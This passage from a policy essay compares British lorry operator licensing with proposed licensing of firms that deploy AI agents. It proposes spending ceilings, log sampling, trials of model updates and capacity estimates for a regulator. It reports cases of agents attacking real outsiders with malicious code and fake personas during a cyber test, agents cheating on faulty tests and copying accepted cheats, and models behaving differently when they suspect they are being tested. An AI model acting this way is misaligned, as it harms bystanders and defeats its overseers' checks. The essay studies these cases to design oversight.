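In a preliminary draft, *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, Liang (2020) finds that a truck's crash rate rises by 43.5% immediately after a roadside inspection. Liang suggests that drivers become careless because they know that another inspection is unlikely for a while. But the rise may instead reflect which trucks get inspected. A wrecked truck is off the road, so inspected trucks will rarely have had a serious crash in the preceding days, and their crash rate could appear to rise afterward even if inspections had no effect. The draft is not a good reason to stop inspecting trucks, but its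 proposal to make inspections less predictable seems sensible.

### Can screening pick out dangerous companies?

Screening works only if a regulator can tell in advance which companies will be dangerous. Past records help, as the high crash rate of suspected chameleon carriers suggests. Savage reports that the 2.5% of firms that did badly in both audits and roadside inspections had twice the average crash rate of the rest. But a regulator can get those results only after a company has started operating.

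Questions about a company's procedures are less reliable. In the audits that Moses and Savage studied, managers answered yes-or-no questions, and some of the answers were informative. Firms that did not file the required accident reports had about 48% more accidents than similar firms that did, and firms without a safety director had about 20% more. The second result gives some support to the British requirement for a transport manager, though firms that appoint a safety director may also be more careful in other ways.

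For a large part of the audit, however, firms with worse answers had fewer accidents. Firms that had sent nobody to an outside safety seminar in the previous two years had about a third fewer accidents than those that had. The seminars probably didn't cause the extra accidents, since companies may well book them after a crash. Inspectors told Moses and Savage that many small firms were safe but had never heard of the paperwork, while some larger ones could produce the right documents but didn't follow them. Consultants also advised companies on how to pass the audit.

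A commissioner who relies on an applicant's documents could make the same mistakes, although bank statements and criminal records are harder to fake than a maintenance policy. Britain refuses about one in nine new applications for lorry operator licences, but nobody has shown how many crashes this prevents.

### What entry barriers cost

Guha and colleagues cited estimates that licensing raised prices without necessarily improving quality, but those estimates are for the licensing of occupations. People who already hold a licence gain from having fewer competitors, so they have a reason to defend the licensing requirement whether or not it protects anyone.

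American trucking offers a test of licensing companies rather than individual workers. Until 1980, a federal commission restricted which companies could enter interstate trucking and which markets they could serve. The truckers' trade association and the Teamsters union both strongly opposed loosening these rules (Econlib, *Trucking Deregulation*). Both had something to lose, since studies generally found that looser regulation put downward pressure on prices and wages and reduced the extra profits companies had earned from limited competition (*Economic-Regulation and Highway Safety in the Trucking Industry*, 1993).

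Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, found that deregulation had not made the roads more dangerous and may have made them safer, though many people had feared that the newcomers would cut corners on safety. Accident data from the late 1980s are harder to interpret because the government also expanded safety enforcement. Moses and Savage report that states carried out 200,000 roadside inspections in 1984 and more than 1.3 million in 1989.

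This is strong evidence against limiting the number of companies on safety grounds, but weaker evidence against the British system, which sets no limit on how many companies can hold a licence. Established hauliers also seem to make little use of their chances to keep rivals out, judging by the lack of objections Kevin Rooney described after the Bath trial.

Research on occupations also tends to examine whether customers get a better service for a higher price. But good brakes on a lorry mostly benefit other road users, who pay nothing for them. If a licence raises haulage prices because companies have to maintain their brakes, the increase covers a cost that careless companies used to impose on everyone else.

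Small companies do pay more for each lorry. If Rowan could otherwise earn 5% on the £48,500 it must have available, the requirement costs it about £240 a year per lorry, compared with £400 for a company with only one. A manager can cost far more. At the £2,000 a month William Steadman mentioned, an outside manager would have cost him £6,000 a year for each of his four lorries. Costs like these could put off honest newcomers as well as bad ones, so a government should be able to show that the requirements improve safety to some extent.

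### Lorries and vans

Vans are the obvious place to look for that safety benefit, since they generally need no operator's licence for work within Great Britain.

Salisbury (2026), in *The logistics sector makes further safety gains*, reports that more lorries passed the MOT and fewer were in collisions than in the previous 12 months. The figures come from Logistics UK, an industry business group. Hauliers needed a licence in both years, so licensing alone cannot explain the improvement, and vans may have improved just as much.

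Comparing the test failures of lorries and vans directly would also be misleading. Lorries have their first test after a year and vans after three, so the van results exclude the newest vehicles. A haulier's failures count towards its DVSA risk score, which gives it a reason to prepare a lorry carefully for its annual test. The results may therefore be weak evidence of the condition of the lorry's brakes during the rest of the year.

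Differences in collision rates between lorries and vans may have causes other than operator licensing. Vans do more of their driving in towns, where there are more pedestrians and junctions, while lorries do more on motorways but cause more damage when they hit something. Lorry drivers also need a special driving licence and must follow stricter rules on hours, which could make lorries safer even if Britain abolished operator licensing. And if careless companies choose vans to avoid the commissioners, vans will look worse even if licensing hasn't made lorries any safer.

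In 2022 Britain began to require licences for some vans that carry goods to the European Union. Researchers could compare those vans' defects before and after the change with the defects of similar vans that stayed in Britain. That would be a much fairer test, although it would still combine all the effects of a licence. The evidence for each of them varies a great deal:

| Effect | What researchers have found | Strength of evidence |
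|---|---|---|
| Screening at entry | Past records help to predict crashes, but many answers about procedures do not. Nobody has measured the crashes that refusals prevent | Weak |
| Inspection | Randomly chosen workplaces had fewer injuries. Crashes also fell at trucking companies after reviews, partly through luck | Good for workplaces, moderate for fleets |
| Threat to companies already in trouble | Most made improvements, and some studies found fewer crashes | Moderate |
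| Threat to other companies | Researchers have assumed a benefit or left it out | Very weak |
| Removal of bad operators | Official estimates assume a benefit, which disappears if the owner returns under a new name | Weak |
| The licence as a whole | Nobody has fairly compared licensed fleets with similar unlicensed ones | Very weak |

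## Applying fleet licensing to AI agents

Nobody has shown how much safety an operator licence as a whole adds, so a government that wanted one for AI agents would have no proven design to copy. It could at least avoid repeating other regulators' failures.

| Regime | Entry test | Means of detection | Sanction used | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British lorries and buses | Repute, money and, for standard licences, a qualified manager | Roadside checks, site visits and risk scores | Anything from a warning to revocation | Slow hearings, with companies often still running during appeals |
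| American trucking | For years, little more than a form and insurance | Audits after the trucks start work | Fines and orders to stop | Owners return under new names |
| Uber in London | Fit and proper person | TfL's questions and inspections, police complaints | Refusal, then short licences | Uber operated throughout its appeals |
| Cruise in California | Separate permits for driving and for carrying passengers | Mostly the company's own reports and video | A smaller fleet, then immediate suspension | Cruise withheld the worst part of a crash |
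| British driverless vehicles | Separate tests for the developer and the operator | Data checks at the roadside, duties to disclose | None yet | The operator rules do not exist yet |

Of these licensing systems, only the one for American trucking failed mainly in screening new companies. The regulators in Britain, London and California examined companies beforehand but then struggled to find out what they were doing or to stop them in time. A regulator of companies that deploy AI agents should therefore put more effort into learning what the agents do from week to week than into reviewing applications, and should be able to cut the agents' powers the same day it finds a problem.

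### Counting authority instead of agents

Rowan Haulage's licence is based on its number of lorries, but the risk from an AI agent depends on its workload and permissions, not on how many copies share the work.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* suggests a better unit, the deployment, which it defines by the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people involved in its decisions, the controls that can stop it, and its intended use. Birch's refund agent would be one deployment no matter how many copies were running. The paper proposes scoring each deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures and approving it only if the lowest score passes a threshold, so good logs could not make up for a broken off-switch. This makes sense for controls, but one of the measures is risk, which the paper defines as the probability and severity of harm. Unless a higher score means lower risk, a deployment could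 be rejected because its risk was too low.

Licensing also requires a way to measure the size of a deployment. For an agent that moves money, the obvious measure is the most it can pay out in a day. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a combined ceiling for an agent and all the copies and helpers it creates, and limits on how many it may create. The combined ceiling is the important part because if each copy had its own limit of £1,000 a day, Birch could double its authority by starting a second copy.

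Money is a poor measure for an agent that cancels hospital appointments, so the regulator could instead ask how many patients might lose an appointment before anybody noticed.

### A roadside check for software

An examiner can stop one of Rowan's lorries without warning and test the brakes without relying on Rowan's paperwork. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to become its customer. The regulator could open an account at Birch, buy a kettle and request a refund by pasting in a fake note from head office. If the refund arrived, the regulator would have found a clear fault, using evidence that Birch had no chance to select.

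Test purchases work only on agents that deal with the public. For other agents the regulator needs logs, and after the Cruise case it should choose which entries to inspect rather than leave that to the company. It could ask for everything the agents did between two and three o'clock one afternoon and compare those entries with records the company does not control, such as the bank's list of payments. A payment missing from the log would worry an inspector more than an ordinary mistake.

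Developers could help the regulator decide which licensees to visit. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers publish "deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on how their models behave in use, including how often they cheat. Licensees that used a model with bad figures would get earlier visits, much as hauliers with high risk scores do. But developers would write their own cards, and publication would be voluntary at first, so the regulator would have less reason to trust good figures than bad ones.

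### How many agents can one person supervise?

A transport manager is expected to work full time for 30 or more lorries. A similar ratio for agents would make little sense, because the supervisor's work depends on how often the agents refer a decision to a person, not on how many copies are running. A supervisor who spends six hours a day on referred cases, at three minutes each, can handle 120 of them. That would support 6,000 complaints a day if the agents refer 2% of them, but only 600 if they refer 20%.

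If the agents refer more than 120 cases, the supervisor may start approving them unread. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a maximum rate of referrals for the whole group of agents. If referrals exceeded that rate, the system would narrow what the agents may do, or stop them from copying themselves, until the responsible person had caught up. No agent could approve a request from a copy it had created.

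This rule seems much better than a fixed ratio, although its effect still has to be measured. However, the narrowing has to reduce the number of cases the agents refer. If Birch responded to a backlog by lowering its refund limit, the agents would refer more cases and the queue would grow.

### When the developer changes the model

If the agents of 10,000 licensees run on the same model, they might all develop the same fault overnight, whereas Rowan's ten lorries will not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much behaviour can differ between successive models. It gave eight models simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

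*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never showed the behaviour, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. A company that moved from one version to the next could have had a much safer or much more dangerous agent without changing its own settings.

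The exact rates are less certain. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, so their improvement may partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

A licence can require each company to try out a new version of a model on a small share of its work. But if a fault in the model affects thousands of companies, the regulator cannot hold a hearing for each one. It would need to order everyone using that version to return to the previous one or accept lower limits. To do this, the regulator must know which licensees use which model, and the developer must give notice of changes and keep the old version available for a while. A deployer's licence cannot impose those duties on the developer, so the law would have to impose them separately.

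### A licence for Birch

Suppose Birch applies for a licence to let its agent settle complaints. The agent pays about 1,000 refunds a day, averaging £20, and the sellers bear the cost. The regulator might offer these terms:

| Term | What Birch must do |
|---|---|
| Authority | Keep the agent to £50 a refund and £25,000 a day, across all copies. Staff decide anything larger |
| Reserve | Set aside £75,000 that wronged sellers can claim |
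| Supervisor | Name an employee who can stop all refunds, and a deputy for nights and weekends |
| Log sampling | Have the supervisor read 100 refunds a day, chosen at random |
| Records | Keep complete logs for a year and hand them over within 24 hours |
| Updates | Give a new model version 5% of complaints for a week, and read every refund it pays |
| Trigger for curtailment | If a daily sample contains three wrong refunds, cut the limit to £10 at once and tell the regulator. Restore it after two samples in a row with no more than one wrong refund |
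| Appeal | Follow any further cut the regulator orders until a hearing, which must take place within 14 days |

The reserve covers three days on which every refund is wrong:

3 × £25,000 = £75,000

Like Werbach's surety bond, this money is meant to compensate people the agent harms. The company would have to set aside another £3,000 for each extra £1,000 a day of authority.

The sampling rule needs a little statistics. In the fake-note fraud, 40 refunds in 1,000 are wrong, or 4%. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them is:

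1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

One wrong refund is weak evidence of a problem, because the agent will make some mistakes on an ordinary day. If it usually gets 0.5% of refunds wrong, a sample will contain three or more wrong refunds on about 1.4% of days, so a trigger of three would give Birch around five false alarms a year. During the fraud, a sample would reach three on 77% of days, with a 95% chance of doing so within two days. A trigger of two would catch the fraud sooner but would also go off on about one ordinary day in 11.

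Birch can restore the limit itself because the regulator could not handle five false alarms a year from every licensee. The regulator would look at companies whose limits kept dropping and those whose limits never dropped. A supervisor who finds a third wrong refund has an obvious reason to record only two. To discourage this, the regulator should sometimes make unannounced visits to re-read 100 refunds that the supervisor marked as correct.

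### A bad update

One Monday, the developer releases a new version of the model. Birch expects a busy week, so it skips the trial and gives the new version all the complaints at once. The new version treats fake notes from head office as real.

On Tuesday 40 customers use the trick to take £50 each, a total of £2,000. On Wednesday morning the supervisor's sample contains four of these refunds, and the limit drops to £10. Another 40 customers take £10 each before Birch returns to the old version that evening. The sellers claim the total loss of £2,400 from the reserve. Without any limit or review, the same fraud cost them £360,000 in a month.

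The regulator warns every other licensee using the new version, then asks Birch for its logs and finds that Birch skipped the trial. In a trial, the new version would have handled only 5% of complaints. It would have received about two fake notes a day, and the supervisor would have read both refunds. Birch was at fault for exposing every seller to the model's flaw on the first day, though not for the flaw itself.

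Revocation would be excessive for a first breach that Birch reported promptly. The regulator could instead hold the limit at £25 until Birch has taken one update through a full trial.

Suppose instead that the supervisor had signed the daily samples without reading them. The fraud would have continued until the sellers checked their statements at the end of the month, and at £2,000 a day they would have lost £60,000. The reserve would still have covered the loss because of the £50 limit, but the false signatures would be grounds for barring the supervisor and reconsidering the whole licence.

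### When the agent attacks a stranger

A spending limit would not have helped in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually did in such tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

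Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI identified, in nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI was the deployer here because it chose the tools, the permissions and the supervision. It could have restricted the agents to the downloads they needed, told them to leave outsiders alone, or watched the runs as they happened. It could also have checked the tasks, some of which wrongly led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It then stopped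 everything within about an hour.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the case with incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The technical failures differed, but he said nobody had been monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

The readiness to attack came from the model. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation, adding evidence to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on. Even with 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, the model attacked every time, although when asked, it usually answered that this would cause real harm. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A clear instruction would probably have prevented most attacks, but a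 deployer could not have relied on it to prevent them all.

AISI could therefore have prevented nearly all the danger to outsiders without fixing the model, by blocking the agent's access to their software projects. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The same standard would suit licensed companies. The developer remains responsible for the model, and a 60% attack rate is a strong reason to test models before release as well as license the companies that use them.

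An entry test would not have helped here, because AISI had expert staff and a competent security team, and any regulator would have considered it fit. A condition requiring it to justify internet access for each deployment might have changed the outcome, and AISI has now adopted that rule itself.

### Cheating that spreads

During the same test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. This is a problem for a regulator that assumes agents fail independently.

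In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how one agent's misconduct affects other agents. The agents received programming problems with one incorrect test, which they could pass only by cheating. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

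A deployer controls several of the factors that affected cheating. Telling lone agents that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such message. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet show the cheat as accepted, and 82% did if it already had. Correcting the record afterwards, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, about a third of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

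The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Suppose Birch lets its agents look up earlier refunds so that they treat similar complaints alike. If a fake note succeeds once, the agents could use that refund as a precedent for the next fake note. Even if the supervisor finds the refund and marks it as wrong, the agents could still copy it. Birch's licence should let the agents consult only refunds that a person has checked. Removing bad refunds from the record also seems sensible, though Vaid has not tested whether this works. The daily ceiling is the best protection because it holds even if every agent makes the same mistake.

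It is too early to write detailed rules from these experiments. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. Still, the gap between 7% and 94% is large enough to show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a group. The developer cannot test every group its customers will assemble, which is a good reason to examine the deployment as well as the product.

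### Who would need a licence?

Suppose 500,000 British companies deploy agents. In 2024-25 the traffic commissioners decided 1,066 public inquiries of all kinds, with about 71,500 licences in issue. At the same rate, the new regulator would hold:

500,000 × (1,066 ÷ 71,500) ≈ 7,450 inquiries a year

The estimate depends on the year. In 2021-22 the Traffic Commissioners decided 1,392 inquiries for about 76,500 licences, which would mean about 9,100.

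SMMT's *Review* (2025), from the motor industry's trade association, lists seven commissioners for 2024-25, or about 152 inquiries each. At that rate, hearing 7,450 inquiries would take 49 commissioners. The true number would be higher, because deputies hear some of the present cases and disputes about software may take longer than disputes about brakes.

A country could find 49 commissioners, but handling the applications would be a bigger problem. The Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain decided 12,345 applications and changes to licences in 2024-25, and at that pace the first 500,000 applications would take 40 years. Inspections would also be expensive. If an inspector can examine two companies a week, or about 90 a year, visiting every deployer once in five years would take about 1,100 inspectors.

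Now suppose only 5% of deployers, or 25,000, need a licence:

| | Licence for all | Licence for high-risk uses only |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed companies | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| Inquiries a year at the lorry rate | 7,450 | 370 |
| Inquiries if the rate is three times higher | 22,400 | 1,120 |
| Inspectors for a visit every five years | 1,100 | 56 |

The higher rate is more realistic for the smaller scheme, because that scheme would cover the companies most likely to cause trouble. Even at that rate, the regulator would hold about as many inquiries as the traffic commissioners do now. The 5% is an assumption, but the scheme would still be manageable if the true share were twice as large.

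Licensing only high-risk uses would leave the regulator knowing nothing about the other 475,000 companies, so most of them should register. Registration would take a few minutes and cover what the agent does, which model it uses and whom to call in an emergency. The regulator could require a licence from a registered company that kept causing harm. Companies whose agents only do internal work, such as summarising staff meetings, could stay out of the scheme.

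A company should need a licence if its agents could cost outsiders more than, say, £10,000 in a day, or do lasting damage to someone's health, home or legal position. The threshold should count connected companies together, so that Birch couldn't avoid it by splitting into three. Running any agent with the developer's safeguards switched off should also require a licence, since a test based on money would have missed AISI. Banks and other firms already licensed for the same activity should be exempt, though their existing regulator could add terms like Birch's.

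### Would licences favour large firms?

Licensing rules would favor large companies to some extent. Reading a sample of 100 refunds at two minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes whether a company pays 500 refunds a day or 100,000, so the smaller company spends far more on review for each refund it pays. Large companies can also bring better lawyers to a hearing.

The terms can reduce this advantage. The reserve already grows with the agent's authority, so a marketplace with a ceiling of £12,000 a day would need £36,000, about half of Birch's. Sampling could grow too. A company that pays 100,000 refunds a day with an error rate of 0.1% wrongs 100 people every day, and its supervisor would have to read about 3,000 refunds to be 95% sure of seeing even one of those errors. It is therefore fair to ask a company that large to read more than Birch does. Fees could follow the same principle,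 as the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain want theirs to.

Software suppliers could sell agents with the limits, logs and random sampling built in, so a small company would not have to hire engineers to meet the license terms, though it would still have to read the samples.

A shop with three employees that pays five refunds a day, none above £50, risks at most £250 a day and would only have to register. A somewhat larger business could avoid needing a licence by keeping the amount its agent can risk below £10,000 a day. Doing so would limit the harm the agent can do, whereas a haulier that switches to vans to avoid the commissioners may be just as careless as before.
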